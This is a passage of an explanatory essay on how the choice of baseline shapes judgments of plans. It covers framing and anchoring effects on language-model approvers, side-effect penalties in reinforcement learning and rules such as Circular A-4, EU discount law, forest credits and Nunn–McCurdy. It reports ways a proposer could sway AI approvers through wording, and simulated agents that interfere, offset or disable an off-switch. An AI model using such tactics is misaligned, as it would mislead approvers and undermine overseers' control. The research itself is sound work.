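The gambles also had a correct answer when judged by averages, but the housing plan with a 40% chance of success does not, because its average of 40 homes equals the number that would remain if the plan were rejected. A reasoning model may ignore the frame when one option has a better average and still respond to it when the averages are equal.

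Conversational models also chose quite differently depending on whether Ge and colleagues stated the probabilities or showed a history of 20 or 100 past outcomes. The leading reasoning models' choices changed less. A proposer could therefore influence some models by replacing "a 70% chance of success" with a list of earlier successes and failures.

### Advice that turns uncertain

For many real plans, there is no average to calculate. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and law, such as whether to start a treatment or make an investment. In each scenario, the chance of a good outcome was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. A gain version might mention a 60% chance of success, and the matching loss version a 40% chance of not succeeding. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

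The advice changed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of the 6,644 matched sets. GPT-4o-mini changed its advice most often, in 63% of sets. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed theirs in about 33%, although Ge and colleagues had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro ignores the frame. In a smaller test with more conversational wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell to 14%, so a single figure is a poor measure of how steady a model is.

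Only 0.6% of the sets went directly from yes to no or the reverse. All the other changes were to or from "uncertain", and how much they matter depends on the approval rule. In 681 sets, about 10%, a yes under gain wording became uncertain under loss wording. If a plan needs a yes to pass, the proposer wins or loses approval for those plans through the wording alone. In another 1,301 sets, about 20%, uncertain became no. If a plan passes unless the model objects, those changes would decide the outcome.

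Wording affected the models' risk ratings most when success was unlikely. On a five-point scale, loss wording raised the rating by 0.54 when the chance of success was 20%, and by 0.11 when it was 80%. Some of this effect could be a reasonable inference from the choice of words, like those Sher and McKenzie describe in people. That inference would not be justified when the proposer wants the plan approved.

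Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies with three of the models and 32 scenarios. Telling the models to ignore the wording and use the underlying probabilities reduced changes of advice from 34% to 23%. Restating the odds in a standard form with both probabilities, such as 60% success and 40% failure, reduced them to 7%, which is about how often the models' advice changed when they answered the same version again.

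The standard form is easy to produce for probabilities because a 60% chance of success implies a 40% chance of failure. A plan has no single complement. The housing plan has at least three true baselines, and someone has to decide which to include. Showing all three might help an approver model too, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They also warn that advice can be consistent and still be bad every time.

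### What else is in the prompt

A proposer who supplies an approver's background reading might change how heavily the approver weighs losses, as well as the baseline for measuring them. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) offered GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 a series of coin tosses that would win $6 or lose some other amount. They calculated each model's loss factor from the bets it accepted.

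GPT-4o's loss factor was about 1.09 when it had read nothing beforehand. It rose to 1.79 after the model read the abstract of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, which reports an average of 1.96 in people. After the model read the abstract of a later reanalysis by Yechiam and Zeif, which found only 1.07 for bets with equal gains and losses, the factor was 1.04. Qwen's factor moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 with the reanalysis to 1.17 with Brown and colleagues' abstract. As a rough illustration, an approver with the human value curve who measures the housing plan from 40 would require a 42% chance of success with a loss factor of 1.04 and a 56% chance with a factor of 1.79.

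This doesn't show that scientific papers made the models loss averse in general. Yechiam and Tarabeih told them to answer using only the text provided, so a model that copied the behaviour in the abstract may simply have been following instructions. In another experiment, they left out that instruction and described an invented study in which people were either loss averse or the opposite. The models again copied the behaviour. It made almost no difference whether the invented study had 43 participants or 10,583, although the larger sample should have counted as stronger evidence.

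Earlier results can influence a model too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave its attempt number and a random previous score below 4.

Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when the prompt contained this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted texts 22 percentage points less often, and GPT-4.1 14 points less often. Two of the Llama models showed no clear change in acceptance.

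In anchoring, a number pulls a later judgment towards itself. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found mostly similar effects in six smaller and older models that estimated percentages after seeing an arbitrary number. A proposer who uses a low baseline hopes for the opposite effect. A housing department that built 10 homes last year expects 40 to look like a success by comparison, but the 10 might lead a model judge to rate the department lower.

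Kapetanovic and colleagues can't say how much of the effect came from the score itself, because the prompt also added the attempt number. In a closer look at GPT-4.1's ratings of one story, a previous score of 1.0 lowered the rating about as much as one of 3.9. The model may have been responding to the earlier rejection of the text. That would be sensible if the rejection were genuine, and nobody had told the models that the scores were random. The experiment also included no high scores, so it doesn't show whether a proposer could gain by attaching one.

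Warning the model to ignore earlier judgments did not work reliably. When GPT-4.1 rated one summary, telling it to disregard earlier scores did not reduce their overall effect, and making it reason step by step increased the effect. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 classified commercial messages, and seeing an incorrect earlier label lowered its accuracy by about 8 points. The warning appeared to remove that loss. Leaving irrelevant history out of the prompt is simpler, but a town council can't always treat a department's record as irrelevant.

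### No proposer chose the wording

None of these experiments tests a model that picks a baseline to get a plan approved. Chandramouli and Gernand changed "saved" to "lost", Ge and colleagues compared gains with losses, and Zhang and colleagues replaced the chance of success with the chance of failure. Yechiam and Tarabeih varied reports of how people behave, and Kapetanovic and colleagues added details of earlier attempts. Models wrote some of the material. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 drafted Chandramouli and Gernand's paraphrases and GPT-5 proposed scenarios for Zhang and colleagues, but neither model gained anything if another model answered yes.

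The experiments therefore show that many models respond to wording a proposer could exploit, but they do not show whether a model that writes proposals would learn to exploit it. To test this, researchers could give two copies of a model the full facts of the housing plan and let them choose only whether to measure from 0, 40 or 100. They would reward one copy when an approver accepts the plan and the other when the approver correctly estimates the results. If only the first copy came to favour 100 for risky plans, the reward for approval would be the likely cause.

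The approver would also need to see all three end states. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell whether the plan's felt value had changed or the approver had a false belief about the alternative. They could also show some approvers many proposals from the same generator, along with how each plan turned out. The students in Leong and McKenzie's guessing game stopped trusting a speaker's wording once the speaker gained from misleading them, and a model approver might or might not learn to do the same.

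## Formal baselines for measuring what an AI system's plan changes

An approver who doesn't trust a proposal's baseline could instead use the state of the world to calculate what the plan changes. AI safety researchers have worked on formulas for this since the mid-2010s, mainly to stop AI systems from causing side effects. Someone who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may not think to penalise it for breaking a vase on the way, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. A general penalty for changing things would cover the vase without a specific rule for it.

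In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as:

- total reward = task reward − β × deviation of the current state from a baseline state

The weight β sets how much the agent must gain from a change for the change to be worthwhile. Walking around a vase takes little extra time, so even a modest penalty should keep the agent from breaking it. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

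The agent never describes its plan, so it can't benefit from how the plan is worded. But the designer still has to choose the baseline state, and a bad choice can teach the agent to misbehave in new ways.

### Three baselines and a conveyor belt

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant on a small grid, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent penalized for any departure from that state therefore has a reason to take the dish off the belt before the customer gets it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

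The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing from the start. It is a counterfactual baseline, like the forecasts for the forest projects. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is not penalized for letting it happen.

However, this baseline causes problems when the task is to prevent something. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so the agent is penalized for every step that the vase stays whole. Suppose the penalty is 1 point a step and 18 steps remain. If the agent leaves the vase off the belt, it loses 18 points. If it puts the vase back, the vase breaks and the penalty ends. The agent has already collected its 50 points, so it puts the vase back, a behavior called offsetting.

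Stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing at that step alone. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, it is penalised once for the difference. At the next step, the baseline already includes a safe vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The baseline moves at every step, like that of a defence programme that replaces its old target, but here the agent has already been penalised for the earlier change.

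A comparison made immediately after the action would miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes a broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start of that step.

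### How much has changed?

The designer also needs a measure of deviation. One option is to check whether the agent could still return to the baseline state, but this treats all irreversible changes alike. Breaking one vase counts the same as breaking a hundred, because the agent can't return to the baseline in either case.

Relative reachability instead counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach. Write R(x; s) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. Without discounting, this is 1 if the agent can reach s for certain and 0 if it can't. With discounting, it falls as the journey gets longer. For N possible states, the penalty is:

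- relative reachability penalty = (1/N) × the sum over all states s of max[R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0]

Suppose a room contains 100 vases, each either whole or broken. Breaking one makes half of all possible combinations unreachable, those in which that vase is whole, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all 100 gives just under 1. The formula distinguishes one broken vase from a hundred, but each further vase adds half as much as the one before, so the last 99 together add less than 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps learned from human feedback. That could fix the problem, but the measure would again depend on somebody's values.

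When this penalty uses a stepwise baseline, the penalties for many small changes add up to at least the penalty for making the whole change at once, provided that nothing else in the world is changing and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. In contrast, a limit on the marginal risk of each AI release doesn't add up the risk across releases.

### Which agents failed

Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with three measures: unreachability (whether the agent can return to the baseline state), relative reachability, and attainable utility, which the next part explains. They added a third test in which a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route irreversibly pushes the box into a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable.

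| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Relative reachability and attainable utility fail | All pass | Unreachability fails |
| Inaction | All pass | Five of eight versions fail | Unreachability fails |
| Stepwise inaction | All pass | All pass | Unreachability fails |

Unreachability passes the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choices. In the vase test, two undiscounted versions pass with the inaction baseline because they ignore reversible changes, and taking a vase off a belt is reversible. One version of attainable utility passes only some of the time.

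An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test. Adding a penalty with the wrong baseline lowered the score to 0, so the penalty caused the bad behaviour it was meant to prevent. A penalty was needed in the box test, where the agent scored 0 without one.

For every penalty in every test, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences. This makes the failures more convincing, since none of the eight values prevented them, but the successes less convincing, since a designer who could measure those preferences wouldn't need the penalty. The agents also had a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if they did nothing.

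### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline that Krakovna and colleagues adopted in a later version of their paper. Their own measure, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. Write Q(action) for how much of a goal the agent could still achieve after an action:

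- penalty = the sum over all extra goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

Turner and colleagues divide this by the total the agent could achieve after doing nothing, then multiply the result by a weight λ. The extra goals can be random. Breaking equipment makes many goals harder, probably including the one the designer forgot to specify. In a box-pushing test like the one above, five random goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner.

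The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent could disable its off-switch without penalty, because staying on lets it do more. In the tests, the agent using relative reachability and a loss-only version of Turner and colleagues' agent both disabled the switch, while the full version of Turner and colleagues' agent did not. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages useful changes.

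Changing only the baseline brought back the expected failures. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person and disabled the off-switch. With inaction as the baseline, it put the rescued vase back on the belt. The full version, with stepwise inaction and simulated futures, passed all five tests.

The choice of λ still matters a great deal. Reaching the goal usually earned the agent 1 point and ended the episode, so it could no longer achieve any of its extra goals. This made the penalty equal to λ and the net reward 1 − λ. At the default λ of 0.67, the agent still gained 0.33, but with λ above 1 it would never finish the task.

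### Larger worlds

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved from grids with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions. In SafeLife, patterns of coloured cells grow and die by fixed rules, and an agent can disturb them just by walking past. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green patterns at the end with how they would have developed without the agent, so the test itself used an inaction baseline. The table compares attainable utility preservation with ordinary training without a penalty.

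| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |

A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state limited side effects well in the three tasks where little changed by itself. Where new cells kept appearing, its agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. The starting-state baseline therefore failed in a large changing world as well as in the sushi restaurant, though in a different way.

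Attainable utility preservation needed only one extra goal here, which a neural network derived from random exploration. Four or eight goals worked poorly, and the researchers couldn't explain why. When the penalty weight λ was large enough, the agent stopped moving. In the main comparison, the researchers tested the agents on the same worlds where the agents had trained, so the results are weak evidence of how they would perform in unfamiliar ones.

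### When doing nothing is dangerous

Inaction is a sensible default for a cleaning robot but not for a car at speed. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car does no extra damage, so the agent receives no penalty for it. The forest developer's gloomy forecast has the same effect, but here the forecast is true. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but a designer would need a different safe default for every task.

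*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that some offsetting is desirable. An agent that goes shopping has to open the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the baseline simulates a future in which the agent does nothing afterwards. Closing the door doesn't remove that penalty. The inaction baseline would reward closing the door, but it would also reward putting the rescued vase back on the belt.

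Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither baseline is satisfactory. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of completing a task from changes the agent made along the way, so that the agent could reverse only those changes. This is harder when a task has no clear finishing point.

They also raise a problem with chaotic environments, where almost any action leads to a very different future from inaction. A strong penalty for such differences then stops the agent from acting, and a weak one may allow real damage. Comparing the probabilities of outcomes, instead of individual futures, might help. The size of a change also does not measure how good or bad it is. A chemical plant charged for each kilogram of waste might choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen.

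### Recent work and language models

The old baselines remain in use. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) penalises an agent for any change from the starting state, except changes to its target. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction, for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a baseline to separate harmful systems from merely disappointing ones. Their baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, including any progress they would make themselves. A second value, called orthogonal, belongs to a world that develops without any relation to what people want. If V is the agent's performance, it is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, when:

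- V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In their grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. Of the 7.8, about 4.1 comes from the world as it stands on deployment day and 3.7 from later human improvements. An agent that froze everything on that day would score 4.1. Compared with the starting state, it would have changed nothing, but its score would be 47% of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

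*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly measured the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating finished systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised. A program then replayed the model's successful changes on the starting state and flagged any that weren't on the list, without relying on the model's own account. For example, if a user asked for a reply to a customer's email, a comment on a related internal ticket counted as a side effect.

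The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and the newest models were not included.

This method avoids the sushi problem because it checks only the agent's own actions, so nobody has to simulate inaction, but the result depends on the list. When a request was ambiguous, the list was empty, and any change the model made before asking for clarification counted against it. Without those tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%. The researchers call their boundary an "explicit, auditable default" and don't claim it is right for everyone.

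### Harm compared with what?

Side-effect penalties measure change as a proxy for damage. A definition of harm must directly specify when somebody is worse off, which also requires comparison with a baseline.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action. The harm is the loss of utility (a number for how good an outcome is), or zero if the person did no worse. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default level of utility instead. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is both below that level and worse than some alternative would have produced. They acknowledge that the verdict depends "very much" on the choice of utility function and default.

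A hypothetical patient's health would be 20 out of 100 without treatment, 50 with an old drug and 80 with the standard drug. The doctor prescribes the old drug.

| Default | Counterfactual harm | Default utility |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment, or a level of 20 | No harm | No harm |
| The standard drug, or a level of 80 | Harm of 30 | Harm |

Only the default differs between the two rows. Medical ethics or the law might favour standard care as the default, but neither formula does.

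The definitions can also disagree. Suppose a needless treatment lowers a very fit person's health from 95 to 85. This is a harm of 10 if the default action is no treatment, but no harm if the default is a health level of 80. Beckers and colleagues could reply that the default level should be 95 for this person, since they allow it to depend on the context. That gives a better result, but someone has to choose the level case by case.

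A default prevents some odd verdicts. If Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, she would count as harming him under a definition that compared her choice with every alternative. Richens and colleagues think it more natural to say that she failed to benefit him. They also object to how Beckers and colleagues treat causes. In one example, an officer doesn't rescue a drowning soldier who would have died even if rescued. Richens and colleagues argue that the officer still counts as harming the soldier under Beckers and colleagues' definition, because it allows holding fixed an event that the rescue would have changed. A better choice of default wouldn't settle this dispute, because it is about causation.

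### What counts as doing nothing, and who models it

Once the designer has fixed the baseline, the measure and the weight, everyone who applies the formula to the same model of the world gets the same answer. The formula can also expose a bad baseline before anyone relies on it, as the sushi and vase tests did.

The formula doesn't define "nothing". Krakovna and colleagues use an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step, while earlier work used a world in which nobody had ever switched it on. These baselines can differ greatly. Suppose a town has replaced its housing planners with an AI system. If the town switches the system off today, nobody plans any homes, but if it had never bought the system, the planners would still be at work. The system looks much more useful when compared with the first baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman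 and Bayati, 2026) extends Turner and colleagues' penalty to scores from language models and other overseers, but a designer still has to choose the baseline action.

Someone also has to predict what would happen if the system did nothing, and no perfect simulator exists for a town or a hospital. Marklund and colleagues assume that even the designer is uncertain how the world would develop without the agent, partly because a full description would take so long to write. If the AI system supplies the forecast, it is in the same position as the forest developer, since a gloomier forecast can make the damage from its own plan look smaller. None of the experiments above tested whether a system would learn to exploit this.

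One partial remedy is to fix the default before anyone knows whom it will favour. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical proposal for pricing the risks of AI agents, specifies the do-nothing action in a contract. The operator then can't switch to a more convenient default after seeing the price, but the parties still have to agree on one when they sign.

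## Rules that take the baseline out of the proposer's hands

Governments have also written rules that fix a baseline in advance for regulations, shop prices, forests and weapons. A fixed reference is a baseline that a rule or an outside party sets and the proposer can't change.

Write P for the result of the plan, Q for the result of rejecting it and R for the baseline. The reported effects are P − R for the plan and Q − R for rejection. Subtract one from the other:

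- (P − R) − (Q − R) = P − Q

The baseline cancels, so success in the housing example was 60 homes better than rejection whichever baseline was used. The same holds for averages, so with a 40% chance of success, the plan does as well as rejection on average, whatever R is. An approver who has both reported effects can remove the proposer's baseline by subtracting one effect from the other.

The subtraction only works if both effects use the same baseline. If the proposer measures the plan from R₁ and rejection from R₂, the result is P − Q + (R₂ − R₁) instead of P − Q. In the earlier example, a baseline of 0 for the plan and 100 for rejection turned a lead of 60 homes into 160.

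Two problems remain even with a single baseline. First, someone has to estimate Q, and if the estimate is 10 homes too low, the plan looks 10 homes better than it is. Second, felt value doesn't follow a straight line, so moving R still changes how far apart the two options feel. A rule that fixes R can stop a proposer from exploiting the second problem, but it doesn't correct a bad forecast of Q.

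### Prescribing the baseline

Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* reports that federal agencies in the United States have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. The agency proposes the rule but must follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. PolicyRisk, a website that explains the circular, describes the required baseline as what would happen without the rule, given existing regulations and market trends. An agency limiting car emissions therefore can't count reductions that would have happened anyway because drivers were buying electric cars. Costs can be subtracted from benefits only if both are measured against the same baseline, which the 2003 version of the circular also requires.

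The 2003 text makes an exception for rules that mostly restate a law that would take effect without them. Suppose Congress orders factories to install filters costing $1 billion, and an agency then writes the order into its regulations. The regulation costs nothing when compared with a world that already has the law. The circular therefore directs agencies to use the world before the law as the baseline, so that the $1 billion is counted. The exception is sensible, but it means that even a prescribed baseline involves a judgement about which decision an agency is analysing.

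The circular's recent history shows how easily a government can change such rules. The Biden administration issued a new version in November 2023, which, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, began to apply to the last group of final rules on 1 January 2025. The Office of Management and Budget rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. Robinson dates the rescission to January, when President Trump ordered it. The reversal did not change the basic baseline, since both versions compare a rule with the world without that rule.

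Permission to skip the analysis is a bigger threat. Shapiro (2025), in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, describes formal instructions for agencies to ignore benefit-cost analysis in certain circumstances. He argues that earlier presidents at least tried to respect the norm that such analysis leads to better regulation. He now sees little reason for a future president who favours regulation to demand a detailed analysis of strict environmental rules. He concludes that the practice can survive only outside the executive branch. Moving it to Congress would not be enough, because a Senate majority authorised its own choice of baseline in the 2025 budget dispute.

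Britain's Treasury prescribes a baseline for public spending in its Green Book, a guide to appraising proposals. The 2022 edition calls it "business as usual" and defines it as the continuation of current arrangements as if the proposal did not go ahead. Officials must include it even when nobody would accept it as a real option, because they compare the other options against it.

Business as usual is different from spending nothing. Suppose a school spends £200,000 a year patching a leaking roof, and a new roof would cost £5 million and last 20 years. Patching would cost £4 million over that time, before discounting future costs, so the new roof would cost £1 million more than business as usual. An official who compared it with spending nothing would report an extra cost of £5 million.

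The phrase "current arrangements" is open to some argument. In the housing example, the modest scheme clearly belongs in business as usual if the town has already funded it. But if the council would turn to the scheme only after rejecting the plan, a proposer who reads the phrase literally could leave it out and put business as usual at 0 homes. The plan would then beat business as usual by 40 homes on average, instead of matching it. To prevent this, the approver has to ask what the council would do after a rejection.

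### The lowest price in 30 days

The European Union has a rule for discounts that requires no forecast. Since May 2022, a shop that announces a price reduction has had to state the earlier price, which the law defines as the lowest price it charged in at least the 30 days before the reduction. Member states can make exceptions, for example for food that spoils quickly.

A consumer association sued the German supermarket chain Aldi Süd over this rule. Aldi Süd had advertised bananas at €1.29 a kilo as 23% off, next to an earlier price of €1.69. Smaller text gave the lowest price of the previous 30 days, which was also €1.29. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether stating the lowest price was enough, and in September 2024 the Court ruled that it was not. A shop must calculate the advertised percentage from the 30-day low, so Aldi Süd could not advertise a reduction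 on the bananas.

The chain disclosed the right baseline in its leaflet but used a different one in the headline. A careful reader therefore had all the facts, so the Court's answer deals with more than false beliefs. The headline, like the credit-card industry's word "discount", is the part most likely to shape how shoppers feel about a price.

A shop can still inflate the baseline by planning ahead. If a television normally costs €300, the shop can charge €400 for 30 days and then take 25% off. The 30-day rule would not prohibit this, though other laws against misleading practices may. The rule does make the trick expensive, because the shop must first accept a month of poor sales. The rule covers only the shop's own earlier prices, not comparisons with the manufacturer's recommended price.

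The 30-day baseline stays current because the window moves forward every day, and anyone with the till records can check it. No such records exist for a baseline that describes what would happen without a regulation or a forest project.

### Giving the forecast to someone else

For forest credits, reformers have therefore concentrated on who makes the forecast. Newer methods start from a forecast for a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, and divide the expected loss among projects according to risk, so developers no longer choose the reference area and the model. *Testing deforestation risk and baseline allocation models for nested REDD+ projects* presents one way to do this.

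Suppose an independent body expects a province to lose 10,000 hectares of forest a year, and its map puts 1% of that risk on a project's land. The project's baseline is then 100 hectares a year, whatever the developer would have preferred. In the master's thesis *Fewer Credits, More Credibility*, Pankhurst found that baselines of this kind give more conservative estimates of avoided deforestation. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023) suggests that a jurisdiction-wide baseline is also more likely to reflect a government crackdown on illegal clearing, so that a private project doesn't earn credits for public policy.

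Developers can still choose which forest to enrol. *Academics find holes in Verra's new consolidated voluntary carbon methodology for REDD+* (Gourlay, 2024) reports researchers' warning that developers could use inside knowledge to find forests that face less danger than the map shows. In the article's example, a developer might know that the only road to the land has washed away and that loggers would clear only 20 hectares a year. The project could then claim to have saved 80 hectares a year without doing anything.

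Swinfield and colleagues say independent assessors and tighter methods are critical but not enough. They want certifiers to wait, measure what happens to similar unprotected land, and issue credits on that basis. Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*, tested how much waiting would help.

Rau and colleagues marked out 27 placebo projects, areas of tropical forest that resembled real project sites but had no conservation scheme. The forest loss in these areas was therefore the loss without a project. They treated each project as if it had started in 2011 and used earlier data to forecast its losses for 2011–2021 in three ways. They then compared these forecasts with an estimate from matched land observed over the same ten years.

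| Method | Average error, in percentage points of forest lost per year | Fit with actual losses (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the area's own past losses | 0.904 | 0.13 |
| Forecast from past losses on similar land in the region | 0.876 | 0.50 |
| Forecast from land that had resembled the area ten years earlier | 0.772 | 0.51 |
| Matched land, measured afterwards | 0.480 | 0.85 |

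Measuring afterwards cut the error by almost 40% compared with the best forecast. All three forecasts were too low on average, by 0.21 to 0.85 percentage points a year. A developer who had used them honestly would have received too few credits overall, while real developers received far too many. This strengthens the case that selection, and not just the difficulty of forecasting, inflated the real baselines. The comparison covers only one starting year, though, and real projects began in various years and places.

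The matched land overstated losses by an average of 0.30 percentage points a year, so projects that did nothing would have earned some credits. This error is large compared with the 0.18% a year that a typical project saved in Swinfield and colleagues' smaller sample of 17. The averages come from different forests and may not carry over, but they suggest certifiers should test their method on placebo sites and correct for any bias before issuing credits.

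### Forecasts that age

A fixed forecast also gets worse as the world changes, and many projects are supposed to run for thirty years. *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* (2026), a post by one of Swinfield's co-authors, gives the example of a project registered in 2012 with a baseline fitted to the previous decade. Fire caused 42% of the world's tree-cover loss in 2025, more than double its share twenty years earlier, and the project's baseline would not have accounted for this increase.

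Waiting to measure the baseline avoids much of this, but projects need money at the start, when nobody knows how many credits they will earn. Over several decades, evaluators may also lose the matched land they use for comparison to loggers or new conservation schemes, as *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* points out.

Higher prices for forest credits would make independent measurement more important, because they would raise the reward for each false credit. The 2026 post argues that better pay would remove the pressure to inflate baselines. Forest credits sell for about $5–15 a tonne, while one company charges $500 to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide directly from the air. A higher price would let honest projects survive on fewer credits, but exaggerating by 1,000 tonnes would earn $100,000 at $100 a tonne, compared with $10,000 at $10.

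### When a whole province is the proposer

Some schemes pay governments directly for reducing deforestation across a country or province. This removes the simplest form of selection, because a government can't pick one safe forest and leave out the rest, but it can still choose whether and when to join.

Suppose the baseline is the average annual loss over the past five years. In one province, the loss fell by 1,000 hectares a year, from 12,000 to 8,000. Its baseline is 10,000, so if the trend continues, it will lose 7,000 next year and earn credit for 3,000 hectares without a new policy. In a neighbouring province, the loss rose from 8,000 to 12,000 at the same rate. Its baseline is also 10,000, but it can expect to lose 13,000 next year. It would have to save 3,000 hectares before earning any credit, so it has little reason to join, although it needs help more.

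In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Yale researchers looked for such incentives in every jurisdiction eligible for the voluntary market's jurisdiction-wide schemes. Two simple measures predicted more than 30% of the errors in the baselines. Governments that used these measures to decide whether to join could generate millions of credits for reductions that would have happened anyway. The researchers found no systematic evidence that governments had done so.

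They did find that in about half of the jurisdictions that joined, deforestation rose temporarily and significantly just before crediting began. They suspect that private landowners cleared forest early because they expected restrictions. If so, deforestation later fell partly because some clearing had already happened, and the scheme's reported effect is too large even if the government did nothing wrong. If the rise occurred during the years used to set the baseline, it inflates the baseline too.

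The basic weakness of past averages was known before these schemes existed. In 2008, *Generating carbon finance through avoided deforestation* warned that past averages would favour countries with high past losses, such as Brazil, and give very little to countries that had kept their forests, such as Guyana. It also warned about credits for falls in deforestation that were already under way.

*Who gets credit for reduced deforestation?* (2026) examines a programme that pays the Indonesian province of East Kalimantan for reducing deforestation. The province was one of the first provinces or states to receive such payments. The researchers built a synthetic control for 2019–2024 and detected no statistically significant effect from the programme. Indonesia was reforming its forest policies nationally at the time, so the payments may have rewarded the province for a national change. The programme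 may also have had an effect too small to detect.

When a government's baseline is updated from its own record, reducing forest loss makes its next target harder to beat. If a province cuts its losses from 10,000 hectares to 7,000, and the next baseline is 7,000, it earns nothing for keeping them there. Banerjee, Franks and colleagues (2026), in *Jurisdictional Reward Funds for Tropical Forest Conservation and Restoration*, call this a ratchet effect and argue that it leads countries to underperform deliberately to avoid tougher targets. A baseline from comparable land elsewhere avoids this problem because the province's own results don't affect its next baseline. Comparable land is much easier to find for a small project than for a country the size of Brazil.

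### Keeping the first estimate

Weapons programmes have the opposite problem, since a new baseline can make an old failure disappear. The Nunn–McCurdy Act, a United States law from the 1980s, requires the Department of Defense to tell Congress when the cost per unit of a major weapon grows too much. Originally the growth was measured only from the programme's current baseline, which the department could revise. In 2006, Congress added limits measured from the original estimate:

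| Breach | Growth from the current baseline | Growth from the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

For example, a missile's estimated unit cost might start at $100 million and rise by 13% four times, to about $113 million, $128 million, $144 million and $163 million. If the department adopts a new baseline after each rise, the programme never reaches even the lower limit for growth from the current baseline, but its growth from the original baseline is a significant breach at the third rise and a critical one at the fourth. Measuring from the original baseline therefore catches gradual growth, which can also build up when each AI model's risk is measured from the last release.

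The current baseline is still useful. A manager who takes over the missile at $144 million can't undo the earlier growth, and Congress needs to know whether a programme's costs are still rising, which a comparison with the original figure alone would not show.

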